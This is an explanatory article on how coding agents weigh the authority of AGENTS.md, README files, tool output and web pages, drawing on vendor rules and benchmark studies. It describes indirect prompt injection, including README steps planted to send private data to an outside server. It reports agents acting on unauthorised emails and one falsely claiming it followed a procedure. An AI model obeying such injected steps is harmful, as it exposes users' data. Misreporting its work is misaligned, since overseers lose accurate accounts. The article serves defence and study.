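# How coding agents should treat tool output and repository instructions

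## What a coding agent reads and why the source of a text matters

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it repeatedly read files, edit them and run commands until it has finished a software task. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used examples. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model requests and enforces permissions on what those commands may access.

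A developer may give an agent only a sentence or two, but the agent reads far more while it works, including the project's documentation, source code, error messages and test results. Many people wrote those texts. Some contain instructions that the agent must follow to do the job, such as the command that installs the project, but any of them may also contain instructions from an attacker. Anyone who runs or assesses an agent therefore has to know which texts reach the model, how they get there and who could have written them.

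### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it for the command-line version of Codex. The cycle starts with the prompt, which is the full text that the model will receive. It contains a system message from OpenAI, general instructions for the model and a list of the tools that the model may call. After these, the harness adds a description of the agent's permissions for files and network access, any standing instructions it gathers from several sources, the name of the current folder and, last, the developer's request. Many projects keep their own standing instructions for agents in a file. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi and Baltes, 2025) notes that agentic tools automatically add the content of such files to each prompt, so the model does not have to choose to open them.

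The model then outputs either an answer for the developer, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests the command that prints the file, and the harness appends the file's contents. The prompt now contains both the user's request and the text of the README. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user, and one request can take hundreds of tool calls. The text these calls return, whether from a file, a command or a web page, is called tool output.

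Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, because reusing the earlier computation saves money and time. A sentence the agent read in the first minute is therefore still in its input an hour later, unless the prompt grew too long and the harness replaced it with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary of the conversation, and the harness used that summary as the new input. Information from tool output could then remain in the prompt in the model's own words, which makes its origin harder to trace.

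### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they work on. If a programmer instead builds a database query by pasting a visitor's name into a command, a visitor can take control of the database by typing commands in the name field. Security engineers call this SQL injection. A program can prevent it by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as a command.

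Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the model predicts each new token from all those before it, whether they came from the developer's request or from a log file. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

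Codex labels messages in the prompt as coming from the system, the application's developer, the user or the assistant, and it labels tool results as such. Vendors train their models to give some labels more weight than others. This helps, but the model only learns a tendency to follow that ranking, whereas a database enforces a hard rule. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the models it studied identified who was speaking more by how a text sounded than by its label.

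Legitimate instructions have the same gap. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, points out that an agent reads a project's rules as text alongside the task, the code and the output of its tools, and that nothing in the agent checks whether it followed them. An operator who writes "never touch the deployment folder" in such a file has made a request, not set a permission that the harness enforces.

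### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was supposed to translate a passage but followed instructions inside it instead. Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, because programmers were building prompts the way careless programmers build queries, by joining their own fixed instruction to whatever text a user supplied. Willison hoped at first for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, but added a note in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the day.

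In those early cases the attacker typed the text into the application. This is direct prompt injection, and its target is the company that built the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker, without ever using the victim's application, plants instructions in content that it is likely to retrieve. The victim's own request then brings them in. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools, and noted that imported code could carry the instructions into the latter.

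Indirect prompt injection is the main worry for a coding agent, since the user is usually the one who needs protection. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads during its work, to make it act against its user's wishes. In November 2026, *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) described it as widely considered the foremost security threat to AI agents.

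### The files and messages in a software project

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that also stores the history of every change. Many public repositories are on the website GitHub, where anyone can propose a change and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

A README is the page a newcomer reads first. It explains what the project does and usually how to install it. READMEs, contributing guides and similar pages make up the project documentation, which people wrote for other people and which an agent opens when it needs to. An instruction file holds similar information for agents, and the harness usually loads it at the start of a session. The sample file on the website for AGENTS.md, the most common format, has one command to install the project's packages, another to run its tests, and a few style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons.

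Almost every modern program also relies on packages, which are code that other people have published. A dependency file lists the packages a project installs. It may be a manifest, which gives their names, or a lockfile, which a package manager normally generates to pin their exact versions. Build scripts are files of commands that turn source code into a working program or run its tests. An agent can run a build script or the code inside a package without having read it. Running software produces runtime feedback, which includes error messages, test failures, logs and responses from other services. Programs often print advice with an error, including the command that would fix it, and this advice is usually good.

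### Where AGENTS.md came from and who writes it

AGENTS.md appeared publicly on 16 May 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) described it as a text file "akin to README.md" for guiding its new agent, Codex. OpenAI (2025) later explained that Codex had needed a predictable place to find a project's coding conventions, build steps and testing requirements. OpenAI released the format for general use in August 2025. On 9 December it gave the format to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body under the nonprofit Linux Foundation, so that no single company would control it. According to the announcement, more than 60,000 projects used the format by then.

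That figure is still on the format's website but is badly out of date. Sharma searched GitHub on 27 November 2026, leaving out copied and archived repositories, and found 1.4 million AGENTS.md files, about 70 times as many as in August 2025. Large projects often keep several, one per subfolder, so the better measure is the number of repositories with one at the top level, which is 719,000. Slightly more repositories have a top-level CLAUDE.md, the file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads. Claude Code has also supported AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026, and where a project has both, one file usually just points to the other.

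Counts across all of GitHub include many small personal projects. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked only at active repositories with at least 1,000 stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. Of these 22,854 repositories, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level, as did 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. An agent that works on well-known open-source code will often encounter such files.

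Maintainers do not always write instruction files by hand. Zarzycki found traces of another origin in a third of the cases: text from a command that drafts the file automatically, a paragraph that also appears in other people's projects, or a first version that an AI tool had marked as partly its own work. In 93 repositories, a development tool had written a block into the file. The web framework Next.js, for example, inserts a warning to the model that the framework may have changed since the model was trained. A program wrote that instruction, rather than the project's maintainers, although it is not an attack. Agents also edit the files. Sharma looked at the 52 of GitHub's 100 most-starred repositories that have some kind of instruction file. After setting aside one project with an unusually high number, Sharma attributes 22% of the edits in October and November 2026 to agents, up from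 6% a year earlier. The true share is probably higher, because some tools do not sign their edits.

An agent may well be following rules that another agent wrote, and the account that committed a change only partly indicates who wrote it. Zarzycki found that 74% of the directives in repository instruction files give no reason, which makes it hard for an agent to judge a strange rule on its merits.

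### An example session

Suppose a developer downloads a public repository they have never worked on, starts a coding agent in its folder, and asks it to set up the project and make the failing test pass. The table lists what the agent reads, roughly in order.

| | Text | How it reaches the model | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message, general instructions, tool descriptions | Present from the start | The vendor; for add-on tools, whoever published the tool |
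| 2 | AGENTS.md | The harness loads it at the start | Maintainers, contributors whose changes they accepted, a generator, a development tool, an earlier agent |
| 3 | The request | The developer types it | The developer, and the author of anything they pasted |
| 4 | README and contributing guide | The agent opens them | Maintainers and contributors |
| 5 | Dependency files | The agent opens them | Maintainers, contributors, a package manager |
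| 6 | Messages during installation | The installation command prints them | Authors of the package manager and of the packages |
| 7 | Build and test scripts | The agent opens them, or runs them unread | Maintainers, contributors, a generator |
| 8 | The failing test and the code it checks | The agent opens them | Maintainers, contributors, an earlier agent |
| 9 | The test failure and the logs | The test run prints them | Authors of the test software, the project and its packages; anyone whose data the program prints |
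| 10 | An issue (a public problem report) or web page about the error | The agent fetches it | Anyone who can post there |

Only the third row is sure to reflect what the developer wants, but it contains no installation command, list of packages or description of the error. An agent that took instructions only from the developer's message could not install the project without guessing at steps that the README spells out. If it instead followed every instruction it read, it could install the project easily, but it would also do whatever a stranger had written in row 10.

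Sorting the sentences by their wording does not solve this problem. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary of the document, the agent should only describe that request. If the user told the agent to do what the document asks, it should send the report. Likewise, the agent here should run the installation steps in the README, but it should only describe them if the developer had asked what the README contains.

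Dividing the sources into trusted and untrusted ones is also not enough. Chang and colleagues point out that a trusted source may still contain instructions that the user's task does not cover, and an untrusted one may hold information that the task requires. For example, part of the test failure in row 9 may come from a package whose author the developer has never heard of, but the agent has to read the failure to repair the test.

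It helps to distinguish a text's authority to direct the agent from its reliability as information. An error message can accurately describe what went wrong without having any authority over what the agent does next. A README may be the authoritative source for the installation steps but be two years out of date. To judge authority or reliability, the agent or its operator needs some idea of the text's provenance, meaning who wrote it and how it reached the agent.

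Authority can also pass from one source to another, which is called delegation. By asking the agent to set up the project, the developer in this session has implied that it may follow the project's own setup steps. Model vendors have published rules on how far delegation goes. The developer has not said whether the permission covers a setup step that changes files outside the project's folder, or a command that appears in an error message halfway through the installation.

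## Deciding how much authority each source has

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should treat instructions found in files, web pages and command output. Under both companies' rules, such text has no authority by default. OpenAI also explains when a user's request gives some authority to the files in a project, so its rule covers more of what a coding agent has to decide.

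### OpenAI's rule on untrusted data

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by source, an arrangement researchers call an instruction hierarchy. Root rules, which OpenAI wrote into the document, come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are system messages from OpenAI, then messages from the developer, then those from the user, and finally default guidelines that context alone can override. "Developer" here means whoever built the application, so the programmer in the example session counts as a user.

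The lowest level, "No Authority", contains tool output, file attachments, images, quoted text inside anyone's message, and the model's own earlier messages. In a long session, an agent may write itself a plan based on a web page it has read, but the page's suggestions still have no authority when they appear in the plan.

The rule for this level is titled "Ignore untrusted data by default", and under it the model must treat any instruction in untrusted data as information. Because this is a root rule, neither users nor application developers can switch it off, but either can delegate authority to a particular source by saying so in ordinary, unquoted text.

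A user can also delegate authority without saying so. In OpenAI's example, a coding assistant asked to implement a feature should act in line with instructions in AGENTS or README files and with relevant code comments, even though the user mentioned none of them. OpenAI adds that tool output can also contain irrelevant or malicious instructions, which the user would not want the assistant to follow.

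OpenAI added implicit delegation to the rule in the version of 27 October 2025. In the first version, from May 2024, which the essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes, only explicit instructions could override the default. Read literally, that version required programmers to add "and follow the README" to their requests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. Apart from unspecified small edits, the listed changes concern other matters, mainly the treatment of teenage users.

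### Choosing between four responses

OpenAI gives the model four ways to respond to an instruction in tool output. The examples come from the session in which a programmer asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project and make a failing test pass.

- Ignore an instruction that is clearly unrelated to the task, such as a line on a web page asking language models to recommend a product.
- Follow an instruction that the user clearly intended and that carries little risk, such as the code-style rules in AGENTS.md.
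- Ask the user about an instruction that they may have intended but that could have serious side effects, such as a setup step that erases an existing database.
- In all other cases, go ahead on a best guess and state the assumption prominently in the final answer. The agent might do this if the README and AGENTS.md name different versions of the programming language.

To decide how much authority a text has, the model should consider which tool call returned it, how trustworthy that tool is, and how much the user probably knows about the text and controls it. The model should also consider what the user asked for, how much freedom the user gave it, and whether an instruction in the text serves that request or leads away from it. It should be more careful with a command on someone's own computer than with the same command in an isolated, disposable sandbox. OpenAI therefore recommends that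 application developers describe each tool well enough for the model to judge such differences.

OpenAI says that an AGENTS.md file checked into the current directory is likely to be more trustworthy than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and that the model should not trust a random web page at all. This order matches how much the user knows about each source and controls it. People who work on a project can read and change its AGENTS.md, but they may have forgotten where stuff.txt came from, and they have no influence over the web page.

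The comparison fits a programmer's own project better than it fits the example session. In the session, the user has just downloaded the repository from strangers. AGENTS.md is in the current directory, but the user may never have opened it and doesn't control it. Still, the user chose the project and presumably wants their changes to suit it. That is a good reason for the agent to follow the file's coding conventions, but not to follow instructions in it to change anything else on the computer.

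OpenAI says the model should minimize side effects such as spending money, sending email, deleting files, changing documents elsewhere, widening permissions and making web requests that contain sensitive data. The model should prefer steps it can easily reverse, and should make a backup or do a trial run before taking one it can't easily reverse. An agent could follow a README step without comment in a sandbox but ask about the same step on a laptop.

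A source can have authority over some subjects and not others. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's customer service assistant receives a customer's saved preferences as quoted text. The shop has told the assistant to follow these preferences on style but ignore any that would change the substance of its answers. The preferences ask for a certain closing phrase and for shipping discounts on request. The right response uses the phrase and refuses free shipping. OpenAI marks a response as a violation if it grants free shipping, or if it refuses but leaves out the phrase. Ignoring a legitimate instruction is therefore also an error, and by the same standard a coding agent would be wrong to disregard a project's style rules just because they came from a file.

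Explicit delegation also has limits. In another example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. Most of the page is normal policy, but some steps would weaken the protection of the company's accounts. The assistant should point out those steps and ask the user to confirm them before it changes anything. The user delegated authority to the page, but presumably had its earlier contents in mind.

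The user's message needs similar care when it contains pasted text. People often paste an article or a log without quotation marks and without reading all of it. OpenAI asks the model to work out where the pasted part begins and ends and to treat it as quoted text. If a pasted article ends with a request to forward private email, the assistant should do the task the user described, mention the odd request and wait for an answer.

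### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It separates principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone and everything else in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the operator who builds a product on Claude, and the user. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not commands. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider the fact that the email contains them when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance.

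Anthropic distinguishes a text's reliability from its authority. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. In both cases, it should treat any instructions in the text as information rather than orders. The same applies to results from subagents, which are other instances of Claude to which the main one has assigned part of a task. If a subagent reads a hostile page and repeats its instructions in a report, the main agent should not take them as orders.

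Unlike OpenAI's rule, Anthropic's passage on conversational inputs does not mention README or instruction files, but Claude can still justify following them by asking what the user wants. Elsewhere, *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to respect unstated standards that users expect, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. A rule in AGENTS.md to use single quotes is good evidence of such a standard. An agent following OpenAI's rule would use single quotes because the user implicitly gave the file authority over style, while Claude would use them because the file indicates what the user probably wants.

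The two approaches lead to the same action for most steps in the example session. They could differ on a harmless instruction that has little to do with the user's wishes, such as a line in AGENTS.md asking agents to credit a particular tool in every commit message. An agent applying OpenAI's rule could follow it as a low-risk instruction from a file with delegated authority, while an agent applying Anthropic's would have to consider whether this user would want the credit.

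Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith accept that clear rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. They think such rules make most sense where errors are severe or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to try manipulating the model. Indirect prompt injection fits that description well, and Anthropic words its sentence on instructions in conversational inputs as a firm rule. Anthropic says it will probably publish more detailed guidance on agents in general later.

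Anthropic also distinguishes instructions that loosen Claude's behaviour from those that tighten it. If a user's message includes text that is supposedly from the operator, and Claude cannot verify this, Claude should be wary of giving that text more trust than it gives the user. But if the text only asks for more caution, Claude can comply, because it would do so even if the user asked. Similarly, an agent can heed a README's warning not to run the tests against a live database, whoever wrote the warning.

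### Why the type of message is not enough

In OpenAI's format, the application sets the role of each message, and the model cannot change it. The role therefore reliably shows how a text arrived, but not who wrote it. If the agent opens a project's README and then fetches a web page about an error, both texts arrive as tool output and start with no authority. The ranking of roles settles a conflict between the user and the web page, but it does not help when the README and the web page disagree about how to install the project.

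The same text can also have different authority depending on how it reaches the model. If the agent opens AGENTS.md with a tool, the file has no authority by default. If the harness copies the file into a message with the user role, its plain sentences count by default as the user's own instructions. OpenAI says this role holds input from end users but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Tool descriptions can rank higher than user messages, even if an outside publisher wrote them, because they reach the model in a system or developer message.

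A single message can also contain text from several authors, as the output of an installation command does. OpenAI advises application developers to put untrusted text in marked blocks, or in a structured format such as JSON, so that the model can tell it from the developer's own instructions. This helps with text that a developer inserts into a prompt, but it doesn't help an agent rank the README against the web page, because both are already untrusted by default.

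### A hierarchy with more levels

In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need more than a handful of fixed roles. Their example includes four instructions about indentation. A developer's configuration asks for four spaces, a skill file (a set of instructions for one kind of task) asks for tabs, the user asks for two spaces, and a tool result shows that the project's editor settings require tabs. In this example, the first three all arrive as user messages, so the usual hierarchy does not rank them.

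One proposal is to attach a privilege level to each instruction and tell the model to follow the higher-privilege instruction when two conflict. The levels can differ from one task to the next, and one message can contain instructions at different levels. Privilege can be written as a rank, where level 1 overrides level 2 and so on, or as a score, where the larger score wins. Scores make it easy to insert a new source between two existing ones.

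Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models can apply such a ranking. In 427 of their benchmark's 853 tasks, the model solves a short Python problem while following 12 style instructions on up to 12 privilege levels. Many of these instructions conflict, and on average six should prevail. The other 426 tasks come from the instructions of 46 real-world agents, to which the researchers added conflicting instructions on up to seven levels. They assigned the levels at random and did not try to disguise the conflicts. A model passed a task only if it satisfied every instruction that should prevail and, for the Python problems, if its code passed all the tests.

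The best of the ten models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 39.5%. Human checks of the benchmark suggest a capable model could reach at least 80%. Programming ability was not the main obstacle, since on the Python problems GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed the tests 89.7% of the time but followed all the prevailing style instructions only 67.9% of the time.

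The strict scoring makes these results look worse than scores on single instructions would. With six prevailing instructions per problem, a model that got each one right 94% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right in about 69% of cases, close to GPT-5.4's result. Zhang and colleagues contrast their scores with the more than 99% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, but those tests required fewer correct decisions at once. An error rate of 6% per instruction would still matter to an agent that reads hundreds of them.

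Accuracy on the Python problems fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model, when the hierarchy grew from six levels with no conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts. The researchers kept the number of prevailing instructions constant, so the models did not have more instructions to carry out. However, levels and conflicts increased together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

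The results also depended on details that should not matter. GPT-5.4 did 8.4 points worse and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did 8.0 points worse when scores replaced the numbered levels, although the order of the instructions was the same. Changing the scores by up to three, without altering the order, made five of six models switch between passing and failing on at least 8% of the problems. More reasoning helped a great deal, raising GPT-5.4 from 15.5% with none to 60.9% at the high setting. All the models date from early 2026 or before, and several now have stronger successors.

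The more serious limit for someone who runs a coding agent is that Zhang and colleagues assume every instruction already has the right privilege. They suggest that the model's developer and the organisation deploying it assign privileges according to how trustworthy each source is. This is difficult for a downloaded repository because instructions in the same file can deserve different privileges. An agent has good reason to follow a README's installation steps but none to let it direct what happens to the user's passwords, so one privilege value for the whole file would be too high or too low. Giving each sentence its own value would require someone to judge the sentences before the agent reads them. The benchmark also contains no attacks, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could label malicious instructions with a high privilege.

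### The factors applied to the example session

The table applies OpenAI's factors to the ten texts in the example session, assuming the agent runs on the user's own computer.

| | Text | Who can write it | What the user delegated | What it may inform | What it may direct | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message, general instructions, tool descriptions | The vendor; publishers of add-on tools | Nothing; the vendor's messages already outrank the user's | What the tools do and what the agent may access | The agent's general conduct; for an add-on tool, only how to call it | An add-on tool's description calls for other actions |
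| 2 | AGENTS.md | Maintainers, contributors, generators, development tools, earlier agents | The project's conventions, by implication | Layout, build and test commands | Code style, choice of test command | A rule affects anything outside the project, or involves passwords or permissions |
| 3 | The request | The user; authors of pasted text | The user's own words need no delegation | The goal and its limits | The whole task, within higher-ranking rules | Pasted text contains an instruction the user may have missed |
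| 4 | README and contributing guide | Maintainers and contributors | Setup steps, by implication | What the project needs in order to run | Ordinary installation steps | A step is hard to undo or changes the wider system |
| 5 | Dependency files | Maintainers, contributors, a package manager | Installing the listed packages, by implication | Package names, versions and sources | Which packages to install | A package or its source looks out of place |
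| 6 | Installation messages | Authors of the package manager and packages | Nothing beyond completing the setup | Whether the installation worked and what is missing | Nothing by itself | The suggested remedy adds software or changes settings elsewhere |
| 7 | Build and test scripts | Maintainers, contributors, generators | Running those the task needs | How the project builds and tests itself | The steps of the build or test, once the agent decides to run it | A script does something unrelated to building or testing |
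| 8 | The failing test and its code | Maintainers, contributors, earlier agents | Relevant code comments, by implication | What the program should do | How to make the change, such as which functions to edit together | A comment calls for action outside the code, or the test itself looks wrong |
| 9 | Test failure and logs | Authors of the test software, project and packages; anyone whose data the program prints | Using it to find the fault | What failed and where | Nothing by itself | A suggested command could have serious side effects |
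| 10 | Issue or web page | Anyone who can post there | Nothing; the agent chose to fetch it | Possible causes, which the agent can check against the code | Nothing | The proposed fix needs a download or command that the agent cannot check |

The agent should use most of the texts far more as information than as instructions. An error report in row 6 or 9 does not oblige the agent to make a repair, but the agent may still run a command printed with the report if it has its own reasons to think the command serves the user's request.

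Rows 5 and 7 differ from the rest because their text can take effect even if it doesn't influence the model. When the agent runs the installation command, the package manager fetches whatever the dependency file lists, and when the agent runs a build script, the commands in it execute. The agent has to decide whether to trust these files before it runs the command or script, because a rule about which instructions to obey offers no protection afterward.

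### Cases the rules leave to judgement

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes parts of the Model Spec as rubrics for grey areas where no single mechanical rule would work. OpenAI also calls the Model Spec a target for its models' behavior, not a description of how they already behave, so separate tests are needed to measure how well models follow such rankings of authority. Even an agent that followed the published rules perfectly would have to settle several points itself.

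It is unclear how much authority a file has when the user barely knows the project. OpenAI makes the user's knowledge and control a factor but does not state how much of either is enough. A maintainer and someone who just downloaded the project might type the same request, and the agent may be unable to tell them apart. The repository's history may help, for example if it shows earlier changes under the user's name.

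Setup steps that reach outside the project's folder are also hard to judge. Many honest projects need a compiler or a database on the machine, or a line in the user's shell settings, and a user who asks for a working setup may well expect all of this. OpenAI advises following what is clearly intended and low risk, and asking when side effects could be serious, but a new line in the shell settings falls between those two cases. A user who knows about the line can easily remove it, so the agent has reason to report it even if it doesn't ask first.

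The rules also do not rank two files that both have some delegated authority. If AGENTS.md and the README name different package managers, the user's request supports both. OpenAI lets a later message override an earlier one on the same level. That works for a user who changes their mind, but for files it would favour whichever one the agent opened last. The fourth response, making a best guess and clearly stating the assumption, is probably the best. The agent can improve the guess by checking which package manager's lockfile is in the repository.

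Asking the user also has drawbacks. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically, and Askell and Carlsmith list needless questions during simple tasks as one way Claude can be overcautious. Anthropic also notes that operators may run Claude in automated pipelines with no human user to ask.

For such cases, OpenAI recommends agreeing on a scope of autonomy beforehand. The scope should define which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The agent must stay within this scope even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's interest. In the example session, the user could have allowed the agent to follow the project's setup steps but required it to stop before changing anything outside the project folder. The agent would then have had to stop before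 changing the shell settings, but it would still have had to judge the steps inside the folder.

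## Following setup steps in a project's documentation

Project setup benchmarks give an idea of how much a coding agent needs the project's own instructions, and tests with altered READMEs show how easily an attacker can exploit that need.

### Why the agent needs the project's own steps

*Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that projects rarely list everything they need in one place. Some requirements become visible only when the software runs. Installing a package may reveal that the machine has no compiler, and adding the compiler may reveal that a system library is missing.

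Using the project's own list of packages is more reliable than guessing their names. In one example from Pan and colleagues, a program imports the module docx, which comes from the package python-docx. An automated setup agent had seen the right name in the project's files but lost track of it and installed a different package called docx. That mistake wastes time and puts code on the machine from an author whom neither the user nor the project chose.

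Wrong guesses can also go unnoticed for a while. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, for a project called DataHub. The installation succeeded, but that version no longer supported an old hashing method that the project's web interface relied on, and the error appeared only seven commands later.

Agents have become much better at setup. *EnvBench* (2025) excludes projects that a simple script could handle. In March 2025, the best method it tested set up 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of those in Java and Kotlin. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) contains 93 tasks that start from a fresh Linux machine, 54 of which involve setting up a repository. A general-purpose agent with GPT-4.1 succeeded on 46.3% of those 54. By November 2026, Li and colleagues had reached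 90.7% on the same tasks with GPT-5.4 and a specialised harness, and between 80% and 94% on three other benchmarks.

Those last figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 64% to 90% of the time. One of the benchmarks also sets a low bar, accepting a setup if a single test passes. Agents still often fail on harder projects. Pan and colleagues chose 200 Python repositories, most of which an agent had failed to configure within ten steps, and Claude Code built a working environment for 71.5% of them. The strongest command-line agent in *SetupX* (2026) failed on 27 of 100 repositories.

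When Li and colleagues classified 904 failed attempts, missing or incompatible packages accounted for 63.1%. A project's own files are supposed to specify which packages it needs, but the README isn't always the best source. The setup agent in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) succeeded on 44 repositories when it could read everything, on 33 when it could read only the configuration for automated testing, and on 15 when it could read only text files such as the README. One likely reason is that a server runs the automated tests after every change, so someone notices when the configuration is wrong, while an outdated sentence in a README may go unnoticed for years.

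Engineers usually try the README's steps first and then work out why something failed. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on this habit. The researchers put wrong commands and confusing steps into READMEs that had been correct, and the agent has to find and repair them. A good setup agent therefore treats the README as fallible even when no attacker is involved.

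### Whether instruction files improve the agent's work

Evidence on files written for agents is mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model with and without such files. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real programming problems, and 138 new ones from 12 less-known repositories whose developers had written an instruction file.

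Files written by the developers raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Model-generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on one set and 2 points on the other, which could also be chance. Costs rose more clearly, by 20% and 23% with generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

The agents had not ignored the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains some of the extra cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping only instructions that the agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

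This experiment can't show whether written setup steps help. The researchers prepared a working environment before the agent started, so an installation command in the file had little chance to be useful.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports a saving instead. With the file, the average run time fell from 163 seconds to 130, and the agent produced 20% less output. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to resolve the disagreement by testing Claude Code and Codex on the same three repositories, in 288 scored runs. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its runs without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time, so it can't rule out a large effect. Khatri also found that runs that nearly succeeded failed because of programming mistakes and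 poor design choices, which no fact in the instruction file would have fixed.

One repository's file in Khatri's study includes a useful instruction, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code launched the full suite an average of 2.44 times per run, down from 3.67 without it, and average run time fell by 23%. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Codex showed no such change, but the warning could plausibly help because an agent can't tell how slow a test suite is by looking at it.

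### How often agents break legitimate instructions

Agents do much worse when they have to follow many instructions than when they follow a single one, such as using the right package manager. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in coding by giving eight models 217 tasks in three commercial coding tools, with instructions spread over the system prompt, the user's request, project files, tool descriptions and other sources. Three AI judges checked each run against a list of about 33 requirements.

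The models met 80% to 86% of the individual requirements but met all of them in only 10% to 28% of the tasks. If the best model's errors had been spread evenly, it would have completed about 1% of tasks without a violation, so the errors must cluster in certain tasks. Most models also did worse as sessions grew longer. Giving four of the models a list of the requirements they had broken raised their share of fully compliant runs by 7 to 17 percentage points. All eight models date from 2025 and have successors.

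Ding and colleagues also ran 32 tasks that each contained one planted contradiction. When the user and the project's documentation disagreed, the models followed the user in 67% to 96% of cases. The published rules give the user priority, yet Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on the main test, followed the documentation a third of the time. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a user who overrides a README step should check that the agent skipped it.

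More recent models have the same difficulty with long documents. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work, such as handling a day's email according to a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The request is short and the rules are in the handbook, as a coding agent's rules may be in a contributing guide. Programs check whether the agent did everything the handbook requires and nothing it forbids.

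The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed every check in 36.2% of runs in July 2026. The best model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 23.5%. Allowing one failed check raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%. But a single failed check can still be serious if it was an approval that the company requires before it pays someone.

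Two of the failures are especially relevant to setup steps. In one task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who was neither of them ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that the researchers examined, including one in which it had searched for the authorisation and found none. No attacker was involved, but the model gave the email authority that its sender didn't have, which is also how a harmful README step succeeds.

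In another task, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted an insurance request with an expired lab result. It had never opened the result, but it reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Panavas and colleagues found such claims at the end of nearly every failed run. An agent's summary is therefore poor evidence that it followed a setup guide, and operators should check the commands it ran.

### What agents do with a harmful step in a README

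An agent may follow a harmful instruction in a project's documentation even if it misses a third of the project's rules. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, tested this with ReadSecBench, which contains 500 real README files from GitHub, 100 for each of five programming languages. In each file's setup or requirements section, they added a step that would send private data from the user's computer to an outside server. They kept the original files for comparison. The attack relies on the agent assuming that every step listed there is part of the setup.

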